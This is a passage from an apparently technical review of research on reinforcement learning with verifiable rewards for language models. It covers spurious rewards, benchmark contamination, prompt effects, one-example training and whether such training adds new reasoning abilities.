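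The correlation alone proves little, because the model might use code on easier problems. So the researchers forced the untrained models to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the 1.5B model's score from 36.2% to 60.4% and the 7B model's from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that often writes code but is worse at maths when it does, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

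The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the researchers withheld it from answers containing Python, but the reward for wrong answers worked just as well on MATH500 under the same restriction. Code reasoning is therefore one of several habits that training can strengthen, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another. These results also mean that the format reward may do more than correct the format, so the four-fifths figure for MATH500 is best read as the share of the gain available without rewarding correctness.

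### How a random reward can change a model

Rewarding half of all answers at random doesn't favour correct answers, even if most of the model's answers are correct. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards lower the probability of correct answers as often as they raise it, and the effects should cancel out.

The upward and downward pushes don't cancel because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move on one batch. If the limit is 20%, a token whose probability has fallen by more than that can only be pushed up, and one whose probability has risen by more than that can only be pushed down. For most tokens, these two effects balance. A token with a probability of 0.5, for example, has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that already has a probability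 of 0.85. A 20% rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit can apply, and on balance the token becomes more likely.

Random rewards therefore make a model more likely to do what it was already likely to do. If its most likely behaviors tend to produce correct answers, as reasoning in code does for Qwen2.5-Math, its score rises. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

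Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. Their February 2026 revision makes clipping the main explanation and adds that large gains on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". This is a fair description of what random rewards do, because they carry no information about mathematics. But correct rewards may do more. With them, the share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. This didn't happen with random rewards. Correct rewards also kept working when the researchers penalised code.

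### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen may score higher because training helps it recall answers from its pretraining data. MATH500 and its solutions have been on the internet for years, so that data may have included them.

To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH500, because guessing the end of a problem from its beginning, which is possible for some maths problems, should also have worked for Llama and for the newer problems.

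Wu and colleagues then tested whether random rewards still helped on problems that nobody could have memorised. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation and 700 with ten. Exact answers were so rare that they rewarded closeness to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined its performance.

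The researchers conclude that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is the main cause of the gains from spurious rewards. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the completion test is for contamination itself. Long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH500 in other ways besides being new. The researchers also say that clipping favours tokens that already have a high probability. A token can have a high probability because the model has learned a method as well as because it has memorised an answer. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar test problems with changed numbers, which recall of the old answers can't explain.

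The results on individual tests also give mixed evidence about whether memory contributes to the gain. Given 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems word for word and none of those from AIME 2025. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, whereas on AIME 2025 the gains from rewards for anything other than correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. We would expect this difference if memory mattered, though each test has only 30 problems. On Minerva Math, however, the model completed only one of the 272 problems, and training on the wind problem still raised its score from 11.0% to 27.9%.

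Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports finding layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall during training with spurious rewards. But it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had only stopped repeating itself would also newly solve many problems, so the method assumes part of what it is meant to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by contrast, argues that spurious rewards can help without contamination.

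Contamination checks are best done before reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on test problems and then tried ten methods of detecting the contamination. Several methods worked at first. After a short period of GRPO on other problems, all became less reliable, while the inflated scores largely remained.

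### What a better prompt would have found

The 7B model's starting score depends heavily on the prompt's format. Wu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH500 with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Without the template, it scored 72.2%. The template is unfamiliar to a base model, which has not been trained on conversations. Much of the 7B model's apparent learning may therefore come from regaining points it lost to an unsuitable prompt.

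Memory and prompting can both contribute to the gain. Given only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the same model gave the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. The template seems to suppress recall as well as the model's other abilities, so training that undoes its effect would also bring back memorised answers.

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, an irrelevant prompt raised the 7B model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Training with random rewards for 300 steps raised it only slightly more.

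Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between prompting and training. They put the wind problem and a solution the model itself had written into the prompt, without changing the weights. The table shows the result alongside those from the other prompts. The scores come from three research teams with slightly different test conditions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 |
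|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Four standard examples from Qwen | 49.8% | 59.2% |
| Answer begins by announcing Python | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| No chat template | – | 72.2% |
| Wind problem with solution in the prompt | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| RLVR on the wind problem | 72.8% | 79.2% |

For the 7B model, putting the example in the prompt recovered 24 of the 28 points that training added. It recovered a similar share of the gain on the six-test average, which rose from 22.4% to 37.4% with the prompt and to 40.2% with training. Prompting helped the 1.5B model less. The best prompt left it 12 points short of the trained model on MATH500, and putting the wind problem in the prompt produced less than half of the gain from training on the six-test average.

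An evaluator who recorded 36% for the small model would have badly underestimated it. The elicitation gap was about 37 points for a budget of up to two million rollouts, but an evaluator could have gained about 24 of those points without any training. The full 37 points therefore overstate what evaluators miss when they don't fine-tune. The fairer figure is the difference between the trained model's score and the best score from a serious attempt at prompting, which is about 12 points for the small model and 4 for the larger one. Part of that difference may come from recall of MATH500 problems, which wouldn't help with a new task.

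This comparison benefits from hindsight. The researchers knew that the wind problem was a good one to train on before they put it into a prompt. The first of Qwen's own examples, used alone, lowered the small model's score to 34.6%, and the Python opening helps one family of models and harms others. An evaluator would have had to try several prompts to find a good one, and would have needed a reason to look. In this case the reason was that about four in ten of the small model's answers ended in repetition, which anyone who read a few dozen of them would have noticed.

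## When one example is enough and when it is not

Most of the results so far come from Qwen models on competition maths, a favourable combination. *Mirage or Method?* tests how well these results generalise, and proposes that one-example training works when the model can already do the task fairly well. It calls this condition model-task alignment (unrelated to the model's values) and measures it by pass@k before training.

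### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained each model for 300 steps on either a full training set or a single problem, using DAPO, the variant of GRPO that skips groups of answers that all get the same mark. They then tested the models on maths and logic. The logic tests included SynLogic, which has 35 types of computer-generated puzzle, and KOR-Bench, which has five categories of puzzle meant to depend little on prior knowledge.

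Qwen had a high pass@k on maths, and both Qwen and Llama had a high pass@k on two KOR-Bench categories, Operation and Counterfactual. The researchers rated pass@k as low for Llama on maths and for both models on the other logic tests. The single example in the table is the one that Wang and colleagues' variance method ranked highest.

| Model and test | Pass@k before training | Untrained | One example | Full training set |
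|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | high | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | high | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | high | 17.2% | 38.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | low | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, Operation | high | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, MATH500 | low | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | low | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Training Qwen on one maths problem produced about four fifths of the MATH500 gain from training on the full set. On SynLogic, training on one puzzle added nothing, while the full set added 41 points. The choice of maths problem mattered less than the type of task. Training on one randomly chosen problem brought Qwen to 58.7% on MATH500, and training on two brought it to 63.0%.

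The SynLogic comparison is harsh because the score averages over many types of puzzle. If all 35 types count equally, a model that went from zero to perfect on one type would gain less than 3 points. The full training set, drawn from the same collection, gives practice on many types. The result therefore shows mainly that practice on one type of puzzle doesn't help with the others.

The Llama maths result is also hard to interpret. Before training, the most common of Llama's 16 answers was correct on 46.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 54.2% for Qwen. Despite this modest difference in prior ability, one example added 24 points to Qwen's score and nothing to Llama's. Even the full set added only 6 points to Llama's score, so there was little gain for one example to match. Llama had already been through post-training and Qwen had not, and this difference may matter as much as pass@k.

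### Practice that does not carry over

To see what a model learns from one puzzle, the researchers trained both models on two puzzles that the models sometimes solved. In one, the model must sort three words under an altered alphabet. In the other, it must decide whether a step-by-step check of matching brackets contains errors. Qwen solved the first in 5 of 16 attempts and the second in 1 of 16. Training improved both models' scores on other puzzles of the same type, but not on the remaining types.

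This differs from the maths results, where training on an algebra problem raised scores in number theory and geometry, probably because competition problems call for similar working and a similar kind of final answer. A model that learns to complete a solution therefore improves in every topic. Sorting words and checking brackets have much less in common.

*Mirage or Method?* supports the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tasks with another experiment, in which one training run only made wrong answers less likely and another only made right answers more likely. With the full maths set, Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH500 from wrong answers alone and 70.3% from right answers alone, close to the 71.0% from both. On SynLogic, learning from wrong answers left Qwen at 1.5%, while learning from right answers brought it to 24.8%. When a model becomes less likely to give one answer, it becomes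 more likely to give its other usual answers, many of which are correct on familiar maths problems but most of which are wrong on unfamiliar puzzles.

### Gains without memorised answers

Operation and Counterfactual also test Wu and colleagues' view that memorised test problems explain the surprising gains. Operation questions define new mathematical symbols and ask the model to use them, and Counterfactual questions ask for conclusions from invented premises. The researchers gave the models the first 80% of each question. Neither model completed one word for word, whereas Qwen completed 40.2% of the MATH500 problems. Qwen still gained between 33 and 42 points on Operation from one or two training puzzles.

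The puzzles' contribution is less clear. Random rewards alone raised Qwen's Operation score by 26 points. They raised Llama's by 8.8 points, exactly as much as the selected puzzle did. Qwen never solved the selected puzzle during training, and its answers to it hardly changed in length or variety. A model that earns no reward has almost nothing to learn from, yet the paper reports a 42-point gain on Operation after this run and doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the untrained model's score understates its reasoning ability.

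Better evidence comes from an experiment that trained the models on the test questions without an answer key, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. On Operation, this raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 83.6% and Qwen's from 27.2% to 55.6%. On SynLogic, neither model gained more than 0.3 points. Prior ability, unlike memorised answers, can explain this pattern, because a model's most common answer is a useful guide only if it is often right.

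### Problems that give the model nothing to learn from

The selected puzzle, an arithmetic expression with missing digits to fill in, gave the algorithm no contrast between right and wrong answers to learn from. A ranking by variance can select such a puzzle because the success rates it uses were recorded during training on the full set, where a model can first learn from easier puzzles. A puzzle that becomes solvable partway through that training will have a high variance, even if a model trained on it alone could never begin to learn from it.

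Training on either of two maths problems improved Wang and colleagues' model, even though it almost never solved them. This is only an apparent exception. The researchers attribute the gains to the entropy term, which changes the model even when it earns no reward.

Whether a model "never solves" a problem depends on how many attempts it makes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in an artificial world with models of up to 85 million parameters, what the models could learn depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to contain a success with the new behaviour. The researchers could estimate this number before training. In Wang and colleagues' runs, an initial success rate of one in 1,000 would mean that about one group per step contained a success. At one in 100,000, there would be one such group about every hundred steps, and at one in a million, the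 model would succeed about twice in 2,000 steps.

Training sometimes fails to improve a model's success on a problem it already solves regularly. *DRIVE* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for competitive programming, trained a model on four randomly chosen problems from LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, and tracked its success on those same problems. On two of them, the success rate rose from 15.6% and 22% to about 80% within 60 steps. On the third, it rose from 12% to 36.7%. On the fourth, it stayed at 12.5%, although at that rate about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The model improved more slowly on the third problem when trained on it alone, so practice on the others seems to have helped.

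*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason for such failures. On problems that resisted training, models often reached the right answer through poor reasoning. Training rewarded these answers, which reinforced reasoning that didn't work reliably. Reasoning on other problems improved early in training, but the improvement did not carry over to the resistant ones.

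*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that something similar can happen in a simplified mathematical model. Training succeeds there if the base model chooses the correct step often enough. Otherwise, the trained model can settle on a flawed method that is sometimes rewarded. Pass@k counts a right answer from a flawed method as a success, so it can overstate how ready a model is to learn.

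### Models that have already had post-training

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on several models at different stages of development. The table gives average scores on their six maths tests. The single example is the wind problem.

| Model | Untrained | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples | 1,209 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general base model) | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
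| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (maths base model) | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% | – | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | – | – | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | – | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

The most informative comparison is between the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The Instruct version is the base model after Alibaba's own post-training. It scored 35.6% before any further training, almost exactly what the base model scored after training on one problem. Training the Instruct version on the wind problem added only 1.5 points, and training it on all 1,209 problems added 2.6. Similar averages don't prove that the two kinds of training changed the same things. Still, the Instruct version showed little of the base model's elicitation gap.

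Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also gained little, whether it trained on one problem or on 1,209. Its best score, 21.0%, came from training on two problems. Training was unstable, and in almost every run the scores began to fall before step 200. This model rarely got stuck repeating itself, so it had fewer points to gain by fixing that problem than the Qwen base models did.

The distilled model is a partial exception. DeepSeek made it by training a small Qwen model to imitate long solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. Despite this post-training, one example added 6.9 points and the full set added 11.7, so the number of examples mattered more than it did for the maths base model. With one example, scores began to fall after about 100 steps, while runs with 4 or 16 examples kept improving for longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models may need more examples to keep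 training stable. Some of the gain may also come from shorter solutions, since this model learned from long ones and the tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens.

Post-training therefore seems to remove much of the gap on tasks that it covers well, though not always all of it. Today's frontier models have had far more post-training than any model in the table, so training on one maths problem is unlikely to double their scores on a standard maths test. This prediction extrapolates from models with at most 3 billion parameters. It also may not apply to tasks that developers don't train their models to do well, where a frontier model might have more room to improve.

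### One example across the sciences

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find a single problem that would improve a model in many subjects. They first chose one problem from each of seven topics in the MATH training set. They selected these using an existing score that measures how closely a model's success on one problem follows its average success on the whole set during training. They avoided the highest-scoring problems because they thought these might make the model too specialised in maths.

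The researchers also had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write about 500 new problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, and used the answers on which these models agreed as the answer key. Another model listed the mathematical skills each problem requires, and the researchers picked the problem with the widest range of skills. The task is to calculate how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds between the strands of a DNA fragment with 11 base pairs.

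The answer key gives 2, but the correct answer is 3. Breaking the fragment's 30 hydrogen bonds takes about 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and two photons supply only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. As with the wind problem, a slightly wrong key didn't prevent large gains.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on this problem for 140 steps, or about 290,000 answers. The model's score rose from 4.4% to 20.6% in physics, from 4.4% to 15.7% in chemistry and from 5.1% to 54.2% in biology. Training on the roughly 8,000 problems of the MATH set instead raised the scores to only 12.8%, 10.0% and 31.4%.

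These gains look larger than they are because the starting scores are implausibly low. Many of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options. The untrained model scored 4.7% on the MMLU-Pro sample, about half of what guessing would achieve, probably because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. Even after training, it scored 21.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%.

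Li and colleagues also ran the full versions of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, another multiple-choice test that covers many graduate subjects. The untrained model's scores on these tests are more believable.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 16.8% |
| Wind problem | 29.7% | 16.7% |
| MATH training set (about 8,000 problems) | 31.7% | 16.6% |
| Selected MATH problems (about 1,400) | 33.0% | 17.2% |
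| One prealgebra problem | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| DNA problem | 37.6% | 21.7% |

On these figures, the DNA problem added about 7 points on MMLU-Pro and 5 on SuperGPQA. That is far less than the subject scores suggest, but more than any of the larger maths sets added. The wind problem had no effect, so the choice of example matters more here than it did in maths.

The science in the DNA problem seems to contribute little. When the researchers trained the model on a purely mathematical version of the problem, it averaged 29.4% across all subject groups, compared with 30.8% for the original and 19.5% for the MATH training set. A version that kept the science but supplied the intermediate results reached 26.6%. The problem also can't have taught the model the facts it needed for questions about law or psychology. The model must already have known them, and training helped it to use them or to state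 its answers properly.

The result held for some other base models. Training on the single DNA problem raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, from 42.2% to 53.3% on the sample of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 46.9% after training on the MATH set. Qwen3-8B improved from 35.9% to 51.9% with the single problem but fell to 30.0% with the MATH set, so part of the single problem's advantage may be that it harms the model's handling of multiple-choice questions less. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the DNA problem gave slightly worse overall results than training on the MATH set.

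### What a failed attempt shows

A large improvement from one example suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, because one example contains so little. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since the example may have been a bad choice. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on seven MATH problems, each used alone. Six of them raised its MATH500 score to between 69.6% and 72.0%. The seventh, a geometry problem about a stripe painted around a silo, lowered its score to 26.6%, about half of what it was before training. An evaluator who tried only that problem would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

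One example can also be too few for a particular model. Li and colleagues tested OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model with extra training on long worked solutions. It scored 8.6% on MATH500 before reinforcement learning, 14.0% after training on the DNA problem, and 73.0% after training on the MATH set. We can't tell from these scores alone how much of the difference came from elicitation and how much from teaching, and the same is true of Qwen's 42.6% on SynLogic after full training. But both models were much closer to being able to do the tasks than we would have guessed from their one-example results.

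The length of training matters too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning mostly improves performance on problems that are already easy for a model, and that models learn harder problems more slowly. After prolonged training on only hard problems, models began to solve problems they had not solved before, but they gradually forgot some of the easier ones.

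## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Ordinary RLVR uses thousands of problems, so it could teach a model much more than a single example can. Some researchers argue that it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while others report that trained models solve problems the base model never solves.

The dispute mixes three questions: whether the base model gave a correct solution any probability, whether anyone could have found that solution in a practical number of attempts, and whether the skill a model gains in training works on new kinds of problems. The answers can differ even for a single training run.

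### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RLVR adds no new abilities. They used pass@k to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. For maths, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on six tests. They drew 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

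With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in maths problems with images. The base models' prompts included no worked examples, which often help, so the comparison may understate what the base models could do.

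They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it over the course of training on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
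| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the new Omni-MATH problems, accuracy almost tripled, but with 256 attempts per problem the fully trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than 1 point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4.

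In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms, training raised accuracy on the new Omni-MATH problems by 14 to 18 points but added almost no coverage. This result supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k. At k = 256, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500, and three of the six were ahead by a fraction of a point on the new Omni-MATH problems.

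The starting models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of the LiveCodeBench programming test, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues' other argument uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, per token. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 of the trained model's answers to each, and found it was about the same as on the base model's own more typical answers. They infer that the base model could already produce this reasoning. But perplexity is an average, so a few decisive choices can have little effect on it. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution each became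 ten times less likely, the whole solution would become ten billion times less likely, but its perplexity would rise by only about 2%.

Pass@k can detect abilities that training adds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's solutions, solved more problems than its base model at every k tested. The lack of a similar gain from RLVR is therefore stronger evidence that RLVR did not add abilities.

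### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has 100 problems, of which 80 can be solved only with algebra and 20 only by checking cases. A model tries algebra 90% of the time and checks cases 10% of the time, whatever the problem, and the right method always works. Its pass@1 is 74%, and with 256 attempts it solves nearly every problem. Now suppose training rewards algebra, because it usually works, until the model uses it 99.9% of the time. Pass@1 rises to 80%. But the model now solves each of the other 20 problems only once in 1,000 attempts, so pass@256 falls to about 85%.

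Training could avoid this by teaching the model to recognise which method a problem needs, but RLVR does little to preserve rare successes. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, only about 4% of groups of eight answers contain a success to learn from, so changes that help on more common problems can make the rare solution rarer.

Yue and colleagues' results fit this account. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved more of the Minerva Math problems almost every time, but there were also more that it never solved. Less varied output explains part of this loss in coverage. When the researchers sampled the trained model's answers more randomly, to match the base model's entropy, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

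The loss of coverage may be avoidable. Coverage at k = 128 was higher with 32 rollouts per problem than with 8, although the 32-rollout run was also shorter. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a base model that used a few tokens from its trained version kept most of the gain in accuracy and solved more AIME problems in 256 attempts than the trained version (67.5% against 61.4%).

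### Right answers from bad reasoning

Some of the base models' successes at large k may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 23% of the time in 256 tries and about 64% of the time in the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues drew. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so it tries more distinct answers in the same number of samples and is more likely to hit the right one by chance.

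Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind some rare successes. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after problems with easily guessed answers were removed, the base model had sound solutions to 5 of 6 problems and the trained model to 4 of 6. Luck also can't easily explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

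Judging the reasoning is difficult, though. The paper prints two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model sets up a valid equation, which clearly shows that it can produce a working method. It then writes 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024 and 805 for one that comes to 905, and gets the correct answer, 73, only because the errors cancel.

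Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same check on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the pass@k formula but counts an answer only if the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, is also correct and complete. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each solution several times.

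They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, since the base model soon found sound solutions to most problems. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math, perhaps because that test includes physics and answers in many forms, whereas the training problems had whole-number answers.

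Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody marks. Suppose that a share p of a model's solutions use sound reasoning. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with a lower probability β. For large groups, GRPO then gives these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

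unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ.

If 20% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time, the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though it also rewards some lucky answers. This argument fails if a flawed method reaches the right answer as often as a sound one, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could then reinforce the flaw. In their training run, many correct answers to easy problems still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

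This reply weakens Yue and colleagues' case on the hardest maths problems, but it rests mainly on one pair of models and an imperfect judge. The judge was trained on long solutions by R1, and requiring complete reasoning may penalise a base model that skips steps. The two papers also agree on a good deal, because we would expect sound reasoning to become more frequent if RLVR made existing abilities more reliable.

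### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' own training run lasted only 450 steps, so it could have ended before the model learned anything new. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged RLVR can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues say that *ProRL* reports new reasoning patterns but also acknowledges some loss of coverage. *ProRL* attributes earlier negative results to researchers training on a single subject, such as maths, and stopping too soon.

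More training steps alone are probably not enough to increase coverage. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage fell further the longer they trained on the same 2,000 problems. A model has more to discover if it continues to train on varied problems just beyond its current ability. This would fit the finding of *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that models solved new problems after prolonged training on hard ones. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which found higher pass@k after RLVR for k up to 1,024, including a lasting advantage in programming. These results suggest that RLVR can increase coverage, although many ordinary runs don't.

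### When every step has to be right

A model can be capable of every step in a problem and still almost never solve it. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 0.1% of the time. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time.

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
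|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Whether this is a new ability depends on how "ability" is defined. The model has learned no new kind of step. But Harding and Sharadin argue that having a capability requires reliable success, and by that standard the model could not solve ten-step problems before training.

Pass@k gives an arbitrary answer here because the result depends on the length of the problem. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would solve a ten-step problem about 63% of the time, so we would conclude that training made an existing ability more reliable. It would solve a twenty-step problem only about 0.1% of the time, so we would conclude that training created an ability, although the model changed in the same way in both cases. An evaluator who tested the untrained model only on twenty-step problems would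 see only failures, even though moderate improvement on each step would be enough for it to start solving them.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They invented four symbolic systems that the models could not have memorised. In one of them, the model combines two three-letter codes by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. They trained the models for 100 steps on single-operation problems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

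The training carried over to some problems that an untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts. The trained model solved 22.6% of these in at least one attempt in eight, and its average success rate on that subset was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The researchers regard this as the emergence of new abilities and treat 128 failures as showing that the base model lacked them, but 128 attempts are too few to show that it could never succeed. In their own example, a model with a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right solves the problem 0.24% of the time. It would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, yet 1,024 attempts would produce at least one solution about 92% of the time. The experiment is still good evidence that RLVR can turn impractically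 rare successes into common ones.

Practice on single steps also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, while Qwen got only slightly worse.

### Learning to combine skills

Sometimes a model is good at each step but can't put the steps together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 25 functions that transform strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess from the names what they did. func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts brackets around every letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "ab", then «a»«b».

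The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then hid the definitions and compared several kinds of further training. One was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its own correct answers. In the tests, the model had to combine functions it had not practised combining.

| Further training | Problems with two functions | Problems with three functions |
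|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

RLVR training on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%, so the model had learned something more general than how to handle pairs.

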